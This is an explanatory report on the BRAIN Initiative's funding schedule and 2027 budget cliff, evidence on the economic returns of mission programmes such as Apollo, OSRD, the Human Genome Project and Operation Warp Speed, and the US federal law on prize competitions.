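|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |
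| 2027 | Not settled | 0 | Not settled (234 if the base stays flat) |

A fixed schedule is attractive because many BRAIN grants last five years, while Congress normally decides budgets one year at a time, and often late. From 2016 on, managers knew what supplement the law promised for each of the next ten years, whoever was president. The schedule still protected BRAIN in 2026, when its budget rose by $108 million, or about a third, even though the President had proposed cutting NIH. The Cures schedule accounted for $104 million of that increase, and Congress separately decided to add the other $4 million.

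But the Act protected only the supplement, and Congress could still change the base. In 2023 the Cures money rose by $298 million, and Congress cut the base by $238 million, or about half. BRAIN's total still rose by $60 million that year, so the cut may not have looked alarming. In effect, Congress had used temporary money to pay for work it had been funding from the regular budget. In 2024 the Cures money fell by $278 million, as scheduled. Congress left the base unchanged, so BRAIN's total fell by the same amount, or about 40%.

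The 2023 base cut therefore contributed at least as much to the cliff as the schedule did. Had the base stayed at $468 million, BRAIN would have had $640 million in 2024 and $559 million in 2025. The end of the Cures money would still have removed $195 million in 2027, but from a budget of $663 million. These figures are arithmetic rather than a forecast, since the same base would have given BRAIN $918 million in 2023, which Congress might never have agreed to.

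The schedule made matters worse because funding peaked for only one year, which is an awkward way to pay for five-year grants. Suppose a programme has $100 million for new grants that each cost $1 million a year for five years. If it pays year by year, it can start 100 grants, but it then owes $100 million in each of the next four years. If it pays the whole cost at the start, it owes nothing later but can fund only 20. BRAIN has often compromised, with NIH paying for the first three years of a grant at once and for the last two after a review.

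More recently NIH has begun paying for several years of some grants up front, and researchers worried about how far the 2026 budget would stretch as a result, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. BRAIN's budget rose that year, but the number of laboratories it could support did not necessarily rise as much. The 2026 spending law bars NIH from making more of these up-front grants than it did in 2025.

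The 2024 cuts affected some parts of BRAIN more than others. Miller and colleagues report that NIH stopped taking new applications for its Targeted BRAIN Circuits Projects, which paid for research on how groups of neurons work together. This was a strange place to save money by the logic of the original plan, because BRAIN had spent years on tools for studying circuits, and the people best placed to use them now had one fewer source of grants. Moriel Zelikowsky, a neurobiologist at the University of Utah and one of Miller's co-authors, told The Transmitter that some proposals no longer have a suitable grant programme.

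### The cliff in 2027

Everyone involved could see that the Cures money would end. In the spring of 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million for BRAIN in 2027, The Transmitter reported. That would return the base to its 2022 level, undoing the 2023 cut, and give BRAIN slightly more than it had in 2026. If Congress instead keeps the base flat, the budget will fall by 45%, to about a third of its 2023 peak. Miller and colleagues had expected it to fall to that level by 2026, but it did not, because the Cures sum went up in its final year.

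As of early December 2026, Congress has not settled the matter. The House Appropriations Committee approved its health spending bill on June 9. The bill would raise NIH's budget by 0.2%, according to the *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association that represents social scientists. The neurological institute would get $62 million more, and the mental health institute no increase. Even if the neurological institute spent its whole increase on BRAIN, that would replace less than a third of the missing $195 million.

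The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on November 16. It would give NIH $49 billion, according to WWNR Radio's *Capito Announces Proposed $110 Million for West Virginia Projects*, compared with $47.3 billion in the House bill. A larger NIH budget does not guarantee more money for BRAIN, because Congress funds BRAIN through separate lines and could increase only the rest of the budget.

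The current stopgap should keep BRAIN's base funding at about its 2026 rate, but the Cures schedule provides no 2027 money for it to continue. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Akin expects that another stopgap to the end of March would let them revisit spending levels. BRAIN's managers may therefore not learn their budget until halfway through the fiscal year.

### What a ten-year assessment counted

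There is little systematic evidence on what BRAIN's funding achieved. The most detailed assessment is a paper by Bader and colleagues, which *eLife* published in April 2025 as a reviewed preprint, together with the referees' reports. It covers the circuit and computational programmes, which cost about $1 billion over ten years, but leaves out the cell atlas and much of the technology development. All its authors work for NIH, and several helped to run the programmes it assesses.

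They looked first at spending and found that the circuit programmes added an average of 12.5% a year beyond the steady growth in NIH's other neuroscience. They describe this as a more than fourfold increase in the rate of funding for basic research of this kind, though that figure is difficult to reconstruct from the growth rates they give. Either way, the increase shows that NIH spent the money on the intended field, but it doesn't show what the field produced.

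For that they used publications and a measure called the Relative Citation Ratio, which compares how often an article is cited with the typical figure for articles on similar topics from the same year. A score of 1.0 is the median. The median scores for the different BRAIN grant types ranged from 1.2 to 2.6. Grants for large teams did especially well, with a median of 195 citations per million dollars. The paper also counts how many people had bookmarked the software on the code-sharing site GitHub and measures how much media attention papers had received.

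The referees found the paper useful, but one objected that it did not compare BRAIN grants with other funded grants. Expert panels select NIH grants from many competing proposals, so the funded research would probably be cited more than the average paper in its field even if BRAIN had done nothing special. A score of 2.0 could therefore reflect good selection, which any NIH programme might achieve. The referee guessed that selection was not the whole explanation but wanted this tested, and the journal's editors rated the evidence of impact as incomplete.

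According to the reply, the analysis now includes a comparison with ordinary NIH research grants from 2014 to 2022. This is an improvement because those grants also had to get past expert panels. Some doubt would remain, since BRAIN may have attracted better-known researchers or topics that were about to become popular anyway. Comparing applications that narrowly won BRAIN funding with those that narrowly missed it would remove much of this doubt, and NIH already has the review scores.

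The paper does use a comparison for one of its other measures. Many of the circuit programmes pay for research in two stages. Researchers get a small exploratory grant for two or three years and can then compete for a larger five-year one. The authors calculated how often a project moved up:

| Exploratory grants | Moved up to the larger BRAIN grant | Moved on to any later NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
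| Single laboratories | 13% | 30% |
| Large teams | 59% | 76% |
| Human studies | 73% | 73% |

The figures for three other NIH programmes that the paper considers comparable were 73%, 85% and 95%. BRAIN's are no better, and those for single laboratories are much worse. That may be acceptable, since a programme that wants risky ideas should expect most of them to fail. But the paper treats the low rate as a sign of healthy risk-taking and the high rates as a sign of merit. If both count in a programme's favour, the measure can't be used to judge whether the programme is working.

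Citations are also an odd measure for an initiative meant to build tools, as the paper partly acknowledges. Hundreds of laboratories might use a piece of software every day without citing it, and a fashionable finding can be widely cited even if it doesn't help anyone do better experiments. It would be more informative to ask how many laboratories outside BRAIN now use its probes, software and atlas, and what they used before.

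### A new roadmap and its doubters

In November 2025 the BRAIN Initiative published a research roadmap for its next ten years, with four priorities. The initiative would connect its scattered databases and add an AI search tool. It would work with technology developers and the Food and Drug Administration to develop treatments that target the specific circuits involved in a disease. It would apply knowledge from animal research to people and support the first human tests of new devices. It would also invest in "NeuroAI", which means using AI to understand neural circuits and using findings about those circuits to design better AI.

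Treatments are much more prominent here than they were in 2014. This follows from the original strategy of developing tools and maps first so that therapies could come later. Joshua Sanes, an emeritus professor at Harvard, told The Transmitter that the work on disease circuits was the clinical follow-up to two decades of mapping. He and two other outside experts found the plans for human research among the most convincing parts of the document.

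Working groups chaired by outside neuroscientists produced the initiative's two earlier plans. For the roadmap, John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN office at NIH, surveyed about 100 people who work for the initiative in some capacity, then sent the results to outside researchers for comment. J. Anthony Movshon of New York University called the document thoughtful but found it vague about how BRAIN would reach its goals. "It doesn't give you something to argue with," he said. He also wondered how much BRAIN could add in NeuroAI when industry is already investing so heavily.

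Movshon's complaint about vagueness is serious for a plan of this kind. NIH staff could turn the 2014 priorities into funding calls with strict conditions because the priorities were fairly specific about what scientists should find out or build. A goal such as coordinating tools better across species is much harder to turn into such calls.

Most of the other doubts concern the conditions for carrying out the plan. The directors of the neurological and mental health institutes lead BRAIN together. The mental health institute has had only an acting director since June 2024, and the administration removed the head of the neurological institute, Walter Koroshetz, shortly after the roadmap appeared. Eve Marder of Brandeis University said that many neuroscientists were struggling to keep their laboratories open, and that planning for ten years might be a waste of effort when nobody knew what would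 happen to funding in the next year. Ngai answers that the work will continue at any level of funding, but that the level will determine how much BRAIN can attempt. Sanes guessed that if politics stayed on their present course, scientists in the United States would not reach the roadmap's goals within ten years.

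## What large mission programmes returned

A moonshot can reach its goal without making the country richer, but politicians who call for a new one often treat evidence that past moonshots met their goals as evidence that they brought economic gains. Apollo, the research effort of the Second World War, the Human Genome Project and Operation Warp Speed all delivered most of what their sponsors wanted. Estimates of their wider effects vary enormously in quality. The best compare places that received the money with similar places that did not, while the worst count all spending as a benefit.

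### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion that year to a peak of about $51 billion in 1966 (both in 2021 dollars), when it was 4.4% of federal spending. Contractors did most of the work, employing 376,700 people on it in 1965, compared with 34,300 at NASA itself. NASA met Kennedy's deadline by landing astronauts on the Moon in July 1969 and returning them safely.

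The industries that supplied NASA also grew faster than others. But NASA was in a hurry and hired firms that were already good at promising technologies, so those firms might have grown without it. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, found an ingenious way around this problem, using the Soviet space programme:

1. They digitised declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology. The reports describe what a country needs to reach space, but Soviet engineers had not chosen these technologies because American firms were good at them.
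2. They compared the wording of the reports with American patents from before 1958, and scored each industry in each county on how similar its patents were. A score above the median counted as high space capability.
3. They compared growth in places with high and low scores, before and after the space race began, in transport equipment and electronics. These two industries received 89% of NASA's contractor money.
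4. They subtracted the same difference for other industries, to remove anything else that was helping the high-scoring places, such as a booming city.

The data cover 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. Before 1958, the places with high and low scores had grown in parallel, which makes it more believable that the space race caused the later gap. Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, the working paper that preceded the published article, estimated the gap as follows (converted here from logarithms to percentages):

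| Effect on space industries in high-scoring places | During the space race, to 1972 | Afterwards, 1973–1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | +42% | +46% |
| Employment | +52% | +43% |
| Capital | +36% | +75% |
| Productivity | −4% | −2% |

Neither productivity figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The favoured firms hired more people and bought more machines, and their output rose roughly in line with both. They don't seem to have become better at turning labour and machinery into products.

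This is the main reason the study calls the wider effects modest. If NASA's research had produced generally useful ideas, productivity should have risen, first among the contractors and later among their neighbours. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said the benefits did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. The effects were also not much larger by the late 1980s, when slow-moving benefits should have appeared. The study estimates a fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each extra dollar of government spending, of about 0.3. Florida State University, where Kantor works, gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the typical range for government spending in general.

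The 2023 abstract called the economic effects "meaningful", but the published one calls them "only modest". The multiplier in the earlier version was 1.6. The estimated growth of the favoured industries hardly changed, so the difference probably lies in how the paper converted that growth into output per dollar. The working paper scaled value added up to total output, which also includes parts bought from other firms. Leaving out that step would lower the multiplier, but it could not explain the whole fall, because manufacturers' output is usually worth only two or three times their value added. The more important finding did not change. Even the working paper found no gain in productivity, and it described its multiplier as similar to that of ordinary government spending.

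The study compares American counties with one another, so it can't detect a benefit that reached all of them at about the same time, such as cheaper integrated circuits. It also compares NASA's industries with others nationwide, and finds that NASA's industries became larger but not more productive. This second comparison is weaker and, like the first, leaves out gains beyond manufacturing. The study also excludes NASA's own research centres and its university grants, which may have produced more basic knowledge than the contractors did.

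Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo (2025), in *Technology Spillovers from the Final Frontier*, looked for these nationwide gains and found a much more favourable result. They used more than 7.5 million patents to trace how far inventions in other industries cited space patents, directly or through a chain of other patents, and used the results in a model of the whole economy. Their preliminary estimate is that a dollar of space spending in the 1960s eventually produced $2.20 of output, after discounting future gains. However, the model assumes that other industries grow by adopting space technology, and the study has no comparison group to check this. Its space patents are also drawn from an industry category that includes ordinary aircraft. The estimate shows that large spillovers are possible, but it is weaker evidence about Apollo than the county comparison.

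Despite its low multiplier, Apollo succeeded in getting the United States to the Moon before the Soviet Union. Whalley advises judging a mission by how much one values completing it. Kantor thinks the spillovers were small because Apollo mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development. If so, a programme that had to create new fields might have done more for later invention.

### Wartime research

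The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) organised civilian research for the American military during the Second World War. It grew out of a committee that President Roosevelt set up in June 1940 under the engineer Vannevar Bush. By the end of the war, it had signed 2,254 contracts, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars, with 461 firms and universities. Its projects included microwave radar, mass-produced penicillin and the early work on the atomic bomb. At the wartime peak, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

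*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) compares patenting from 1930 to 1970 across clusters, each consisting of one field of technology in one US county. The clusters differed in the share of their patents between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD research. Patenting followed parallel trends until 1940, but by 1970 the clusters with the most OSRD research were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with none.

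The most dramatic case was Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of MIT's wartime radar laboratory. Its communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell back to their earlier level when it ended. Patenting rose sharply again in the 1950s, and by 1965 it was more than ten times its pre-war level. This later growth suggests that the wartime funding did more than produce wartime inventions.

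Gross and Sampat tested several explanations for this second rise. Neither patents that built directly on OSRD inventions nor patents by OSRD's former contractors accounted for it. Cold War research funding also seems an unlikely explanation, because the effect was about as large in clusters that received little of it. Gross and Sampat did find that new firms entered these clusters, firms from elsewhere moved research there, and local inventors cited one another more. They conclude that the war brought together enough skilled people and companies for the clusters to keep growing without further help.

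Almost all of the effect came from counties that were already in the top 5% for patents in the 1930s. Patenting also declined after the war in clusters with only a little OSRD research, so some of the growth may have been invention moving from one place to another. Counties with OSRD research had roughly 90% more employment in the related electrical industries in 1980, but the study doesn't establish how much of this was new employment and how much came at the expense of other counties.

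They therefore also compared countries, and found that in the technologies where OSRD had been most active, patenting rose over 50% more in the United States after the war than in Britain and France. Movement within the United States can't easily explain this, though inventors moving from Europe to America could have contributed.

These results are compatible with the ones for Apollo, because Gross and Sampat counted patents, and a place can produce many more patents without its factories becoming more productive. The research was also different. Radar engineers in 1940 were working in a new field in which few Americans had direct experience, and electronics, where most of the later growth occurred, went on to have a huge civilian market, unlike Moon landers. In the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), Sampat said OSRD shows that research aimed at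 specific problems can have long-run economic effects, but he was wary of generalising from what was probably the biggest single shock to federal research funding in American history.

### The Human Genome Project

In 1990 the Human Genome Project set out to read the sequence of human DNA within 15 years. Its leaders declared it complete in 2003, although the technology of the time could not read some repetitive stretches, which scientists finished in 2022. Unlike most moonshots, the project has a well-known estimate of its economic return. Battelle (2011), a report by a research institute in Ohio, put the federal cost at $3.8 billion and the resulting economic output between 1988 and 2010 at $796 billion. The claim that every dollar invested returned $141 comes from dividing that output by the inflation-adjusted cost.

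Battelle used an input-output model, which is based on a table of what each industry buys from the others. In an invented example, a company sells $10 million of DNA-sequencing machines, buys $4 million of parts, and pays staff who spend $3 million in local shops. The model adds these to get $17 million of output. This counts the parts twice, because the price of the machines already includes them. A more serious problem is that the model in effect assumes the company's engineers would have produced and spent nothing without the genome project, when they might have built medical scanners and spent their wages in the same shops.

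Drake's *What is the Human Genome Worth?* reported economists' doubts about the figure soon after it appeared. Battelle repeated the exercise in 2013, this time including later federal spending on genomics, and arrived at $965 billion, or $178 per dollar. The Scientist's *Genomics Investment Boosts US Economy* (2013) reported critics' objection that the private sector and other funders had also invested in the field, so Battelle was crediting the government with the results of other people's spending. A return calculated this way will also tend to rise as long as companies keep selling genetic products, whether or not those products owe much to the original project.

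Others objected that Battelle had measured the wrong thing. The economist Robert Topel told *Nature* that the question was what health benefits people had got from the research and would get in future. *The Human Genome Project Is Responsible for Eleventy Gajillion Dollars of Economic Activity* (2013), a blog post that quotes Topel, replies that Battelle had set out to quantify economic activity. That is a fair description of the report, but economic activity is not the same as benefit. A drug that cured a disease with one cheap pill might generate less economic activity than a drug that patients had to take for life.

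The reports' sponsors also had an interest in a high estimate. Gitlin, an analyst at the federal genome institute, notes that the Life Technologies Foundation commissioned the first report. The foundation was related to a company that sold sequencing equipment. An advocacy group for medical research funding commissioned the second report.

The project's history suggests a more modest estimate of its effect. In 1998 a new private company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the human genome. It began work on human DNA in September 1999 and published a draft in 2001, at the same time as the public project and partly using the public data. Without the federal programme, somebody would probably still have produced a sequence within a few years of 2003. The programme's distinctive contribution was to give the sequence away, whereas Celera sold access to its version. The value of free access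 depends on how much research a paywall would have prevented, which an input-output model cannot estimate.

### Operation Warp Speed

On May 15, 2020, the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort by the health and defence departments to deliver 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, the first of them by January 2021. Its budget grew from about $10 billion to about $18 billion by the autumn. Vaccines normally take years to develop, largely because companies wait for each step to succeed before paying for the next. Warp Speed shortened the process in three ways.

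Operation Warp Speed backed several vaccines in parallel, using three different technologies. If each of six vaccines had an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would have been 88%. The true figure was probably lower, because the vaccines all targeted the same viral protein and could have failed for the same reason.

It also paid for manufacturing at risk, which means building production lines and filling vials before trials show whether the vaccine works. If the trial fails, the manufacturer discards the doses. A company would seldom risk that much of its own money, but for the government a few hundred million dollars of wasted vaccine was a small loss compared with another month of the pandemic.

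Finally, it made advance purchases, contracts to buy a fixed number of doses at a fixed price before anyone knew whether regulators would allow their use. Pfizer's contract was almost entirely pull funding, because the company paid for its own development and would receive $1.95 billion for 100 million doses once it could deliver an authorised product. Moderna also received push funding, because the government paid for its trials.

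| Developer | Technology | US commitment by August 2020 | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | About $2.5 billion | December 18, 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | About $1.5 billion | February 27, 2021 |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion | None |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
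| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | About $2 billion | None |

The first doses arrived on time, and deliveries passed 300 million in the spring of 2021. Distribution was slower than promised. Officials had talked of vaccinating 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then.

It is harder to say how much sooner the vaccines came because of Warp Speed. Moderna had injected its first volunteer in March 2020, two months before the programme began, and BioNTech had support from the German government. Both companies would surely have continued without the programme. The American money probably mattered most in increasing the number of doses available in early 2021 and in supporting Moderna, which had never brought a product to market and could not easily have paid for large trials and factories at the same time.

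The programme had to save only a little time to be worthwhile. American output was about $21 trillion a year, or $400 billion a week. If the pandemic was holding output down by 5%, ending that loss one week sooner would have been worth $20 billion, more than the programme's whole budget, before counting any lives saved. This is a break-even calculation, not a measured effect, and vaccines did not end the losses overnight. But the margin is so wide that Warp Speed has a stronger economic case than Apollo, even though its economic benefit came from reaching its goal and nobody expected it to make factories more productive.

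### Four conditions, and the problem of hindsight

A common and plausible explanation for these successes has four parts: a testable end point, underlying science that researchers already understood, a great deal of money, and one manager accountable for the result. But anyone can find something that a handful of winners have in common, so a fairer test includes programmes that did not succeed or whose success is hard to judge.

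President Obama started the Cancer Moonshot in 2016 with the aim of making ten years' progress against cancer in five, and President Biden relaunched it in 2022. President Nixon had already invoked the Moon landing in 1971 when he asked Congress for a campaign against cancer. The Moonshot's main funding came from the 21st Century Cures Act, which also funded part of the BRAIN Initiative. The Act authorised $1.8 billion for the Moonshot over seven years, about 4% of what the National Cancer Institute spent in that period.

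Nobody could tell in 2021 whether the first goal had been met, because a year's progress had never been defined. Biden's version had a much clearer goal of cutting the age-adjusted death rate from cancer by at least half within 25 years. But the rate had already fallen by about a third between 1991 and 2022, largely because of less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Halving it in 25 years requires a fall of about 2.7% a year, roughly twice the earlier pace. If the rate has halved by 2047, the Moonshot will be one of many possible causes.

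The Cancer Moonshot lacked most of the four conditions, so we can't tell from it which of them matter. The effort to develop an HIV vaccine is a more useful case. In 1997 President Clinton, explicitly recalling Kennedy, set a goal of developing a vaccine within ten years. The end point was as testable as Warp Speed's and the government spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but there is still no vaccine.

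| Programme | Testable end point | Science understood at the start | Money | In charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Yes | Mostly | 4.4% of federal spending at its peak | One agency head |
| OSRD | For each project, but not overall | Often not | Over $9 billion (2022 dollars) | One director |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes, but methods were slow | $3.8 billion | Two US agencies and foreign partners |
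| Warp Speed | Yes | Mostly | About $18 billion | Two leaders |
| HIV vaccine goal | Yes | No | Hundreds of millions a year | Several NIH offices |
| Cancer Moonshot | Only from 2022 | Varies by cancer | $1.8 billion over seven years | Several agencies |

The single manager is the weakest item on the list. The Human Genome Project had none, and Warp Speed divided the job between a scientist from the drug industry and an army general. Money is probably necessary, but the amount needed depends on the task. The genome project cost a small fraction of what Apollo did.

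A testable end point is valuable because it shows whether a programme has reached its goal. Having one did not bring an HIV vaccine any closer, but it let everyone see in 2007 that the goal had not been reached. A vague programme can avoid ever failing in public, so a list of failed moonshots will contain too few vague ones.

How well researchers understood the science best explains the difference between the two vaccine efforts. Most people who caught COVID-19 recovered, so researchers knew that the immune system could defeat the virus, and they had already studied related viruses for years. The immune system almost never clears HIV, which also mutates very quickly. Clinton's announcement did lead to a new vaccine research centre at NIH, and its scientists later helped to design Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, which was a considerable but unplanned return.

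OSRD is an exception, because some of its greatest successes came from problems that experts had barely considered before the war. Its work on synthetic penicillin failed despite early enthusiasm, while its effort to mass-produce the natural drug succeeded. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) points out that people who want to copy the wartime model usually invoke the Manhattan Project, although it was one of dozens of programmes OSRD started. Someone who copies only the atomic bomb project will miss the other projects that made individual failures tolerable. OSRD also worked with military officers who could say what they needed and put the results into use. The government was similarly the buyer for Apollo and Warp Speed, but progress against cancer has no single customer.

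It is also much easier to call the science "understood" after a project has worked. When Warp Speed began in May 2020, no regulator had fully approved an mRNA vaccine for people. If both mRNA vaccines had failed, commentators would now cite them as an example of staking a national programme on an unproven technology. The managers could not be sure that mRNA would work, so they also paid for four vaccines that did not use it.

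## The legal authority to award prizes

Until 1999, few federal agencies had explicit legal permission to offer prizes. Congress first gave that permission to a few agencies one at a time, then in 2010 to all of them. Any agency may now offer a prize of any size if it follows certain steps, but few prizes have been large. In fiscal year 2018, the median purse under the 2010 law was $80,000.

### Separate powers for separate agencies

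In April 1999, at the request of President Clinton's National Economic Council, the National Academy of Engineering held a workshop on whether the government should sponsor prizes. In the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the steering committee recommended that agencies try "limited experiments" with prizes alongside grants and contracts, and that Congress consider giving agencies explicit authority to award them. Because the idea was untested, the committee also wanted regular evaluations and a time limit.

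That October, Congress authorised the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, to award up to $10 million a year in cash prizes. A senior Pentagon official had to approve any competition that would award more than $1 million. The power was due to expire in September 2003, but Congress kept it in force and in 2006 extended it to the military departments. The Congressional Research Service lists the laws that gave similar powers to other agencies:

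| Year | Agency | What Congress allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | DARPA | Cash prizes for research and prototypes with military uses |
| 2005 | NASA | Cash prizes for space and aeronautics research |
| 2005 | Department of Energy | Cash prizes for breakthroughs in energy research and its commercial use |
| 2006 | Department of Health and Human Services | Prize payments for medical defences against biological threats |
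| 2007 | National Science Foundation | Prizes for basic research, using donated money |

The terms varied widely between agencies. NASA could offer a prize of any size but had to have all the money before announcing it. NSF had permission to fund prizes with donated money, so it first had to find a donor. Agencies without a prize law had to work out whether their authority to make grants, sign contracts or form partnerships also allowed them to award prizes.

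### From Kalil's proposal to a general law

In *Prizes for Technological Innovation*, Thomas Kalil (2006) argued that the government was using prizes far too little. As one example, he cited the more than $900 million that NASA paid Lockheed Martin to build the X-33, a prototype for a reusable spacecraft. NASA cancelled the programme because of problems with the fuel tanks, and nobody expected the company to return the money. If NASA had offered a prize instead, it would have owed nothing. But Kalil accepted that prizes do not suit every project, since physicists could not raise billions of dollars for a particle accelerator in the hope of winning a prize.

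He proposed federal spending in five areas:

| Area | Proposed federal money | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Space | $100 million a year, later 2–3% of NASA's budget | $20 million for landing a robotic rover on the Moon |
| African agriculture | $50–100 million a year | Drought-resistant sorghum |
| Energy and climate | $100–200 million a year | Buildings that generate all the energy they use |
| Learning technology | $100 million a year | Software that measurably improves children's reading |
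| Vaccines | About $4 billion in total | Promises to buy vaccines for malaria, HIV and four other diseases |

Leaving out the vaccines, this comes to between $350 million and $500 million a year. Kalil described some of the amounts as rough judgements.

He also proposed ways to make prizes a normal part of government. Congress could keep passing a law for each agency, which would let each committee learn about the method, or pass one law for all of them, which would be more efficient. He recommended that each agency appoint someone to look for good uses of prizes, that the White House bring these people together to share what they learned, and that an outside body such as the National Academy of Sciences periodically evaluate the results.

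Kalil could act on much of this after he became a deputy director of OSTP under President Obama. In March 2010, OMB issued guidance on which existing powers agencies could use to run prizes, and told each agency to choose at least one person to lead the work. That September, the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other agencies, launched Challenge.gov, a public website for federal competitions. This history comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Effective Methods across Federal Agencies*, by Cristin Dorgelo, who led OSTP's work on prizes from 2011 to 2014.

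Agencies were already running prize competitions before the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act passed in December 2010. Challenge.gov listed 57 competitions from 27 agencies in its first three months, according to the White House's *Congress Grants Broad Prize Authority to All Federal Agencies*, which Kalil co-wrote when the Act passed. He and his co-author expected the Act to help by giving agencies "a simple and clear legal path". With such a path, a programme manager with an idea for a prize would no longer need a lawyer to piece together the authority for it.

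### What the law requires

*Prize competitions*, section 3719 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, contains the current general prize law. Congress amended it substantially in January 2017. The latest change, in December 2022, only updated references to another law.

An agency may award prizes to stimulate innovation that could advance its mission. The law describes three kinds of prize. A point solution prize pays for solving a well-defined problem, such as how to build a lead detector. An exposition prize draws attention to a broad range of ideas that others might develop. A participation prize encourages contestants to change their behaviour or learn new skills. The law also allows any other kind that the agency head thinks appropriate, so an agency's lawyers need to worry less about which category a prize fits than about whether it serves the agency's mission.

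The agency must consult widely on the topic and advertise the competition. It must also publish a notice on a public government website stating the subject, the entry rules, the registration process, the prize amount and the basis for choosing a winner. Until 2017, this notice had to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The rules on who may win are fairly strict. Federal employees cannot win for work they do in their jobs. A company must be incorporated in the United States and have its main place of business there. An individual must be a US citizen or permanent resident, even when competing as part of a group. A foreign doctoral student at an American university therefore could not win a cash prize alone, although a private university could presumably enter with the student's help and win. Since 2017, these limits have applied only to cash prizes, so an agency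 could apparently give a foreign team a non-cash award.

Entrants must accept the risks of taking part and waive any claims against the government and its contractors, even for injuries that result from negligence, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Agencies can't make entrants waive claims over an agency's misuse of their inventions or trade secrets. Entrants must also have liability insurance, or show that they could pay, in case they injure someone or damage government property. Insurance can be a serious expense for a small team, and since 2017 agencies have been able to waive this requirement.

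The government gains no rights in an entrant's invention without written consent, though it may negotiate a licence. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a 2020 contest in which GSA sought software to find unfavourable terms in licence agreements. The prize money totalled only $20,000, and GSA was able to license all three winning entries. An agency that wants to use or publish the winning design should say so in the contest rules, because a winner who has already been paid has little reason to agree.

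Judges may come from outside the government. They can't work for an entrant, have a financial interest in one, or be related to one. Judging panels are exempt from the law on federal advisory committees, so the agency has many fewer procedures to follow.

An agency may add money from companies, charities and other governments to its own, as long as it does not favour the donors in return. The 2017 amendments let agencies ask for such money as well as accept it, and let companies run competitions for them, which previously only nonprofits could do. Partnerships were already common. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2017 OSTP finding that 73% of competitions under the general law had formal partners, compared with 30% under other laws.

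An agency can't announce a prize until Congress has appropriated the whole purse or outside sponsors have promised it in writing. Money that Congress appropriates for purses stays available until the agency spends it, whereas many appropriations expire after a fixed period. A team can therefore work on a problem for five years with some confidence that the purse will still be there, which is more security than researchers in the BRAIN Initiative have had. A later Congress could still pass a law taking back unspent money. The agency also has to reserve the whole purse from the first day, even if nobody ever wins it.

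The agency head must approve any competition that would award more than $1 million. Before offering more than $50 million, the agency must notify two congressional committees and wait 30 days.

The law has no time limit, although the 1999 committee recommended one. It requires OSTP to report to Congress every two years on each competition's goals, costs and results, and on why a prize was better than a grant or a contract. OSTP gets this information from the agencies, which are unlikely to report that they chose the wrong method. The law does not require the outside evaluation that Kalil wanted.

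### A $60 million prize, from idea to payment

Suppose an agency wants a machine that can find lead water pipes under a street without digging. It decides to offer $60 million, of which a charitable foundation will provide $20 million. (The prize is invented, but the steps follow the current law.)

1. **Choosing the topic.** Staff consult water companies, engineers and other agencies. They record why they prefer a prize to a contract, since OSTP will have to explain this to Congress.
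2. **Securing the money.** The agency sets aside $40 million from its appropriations, and the foundation commits its $20 million in writing. Until both are in place, the agency can't announce the prize.
3. **Getting approval.** The agency head signs off, because the award would exceed $1 million. The law doesn't say when this must happen, but a careful lawyer would want the signature before the announcement.
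4. **Notifying Congress.** The agency writes to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee, then waits 30 days. The committees do not have to vote, although members who dislike the idea have time to object.
5. **Announcing the prize.** The agency publishes the notice and advertises the contest.
6. **Running the contest.** Teams register, sign the waiver and show proof of insurance, which the agency is unlikely to waive for machines that will operate near gas mains. The judges test the machines on streets where the water company already knows what the pipes are made of.
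7. **Paying the winner.** The agency confirms that the winning team is eligible and pays it $60 million. The team keeps its patents, and the agency can negotiate a licence if it wants to use the design.

If no machine passes, the agency's $40 million does not expire, so the agency could run the contest again. The terms of the foundation's written commitment determine what happens to its $20 million.

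The $50 million threshold applies to the amount offered, so the agency must notify Congress even if nobody wins. It also applies to each competition separately, so an agency could apparently avoid the notice by running two $30 million contests, one for finding the pipes and another for replacing them.

A prize of this size would be very unusual. The 67 competitions that agencies ran under the general law in fiscal year 2018 offered a little over $37 million in total.

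### Why the Energy Department was slow to use its power

The Department of Energy has had its own prize authority since 2005, but for more than a decade it made little use of it beyond student competitions and a large lighting prize that Congress had ordered. Innovation Waypoints reports that the main obstacle was a lack of delegation. Congress usually gives a new power to the Secretary, who delegates it over time to the officials who run programmes, but the Secretary did not delegate the prize authority because hardly anyone was asking for it. Staff who wanted to offer more than $1 million had to persuade every level of management up to the Secretary's office.

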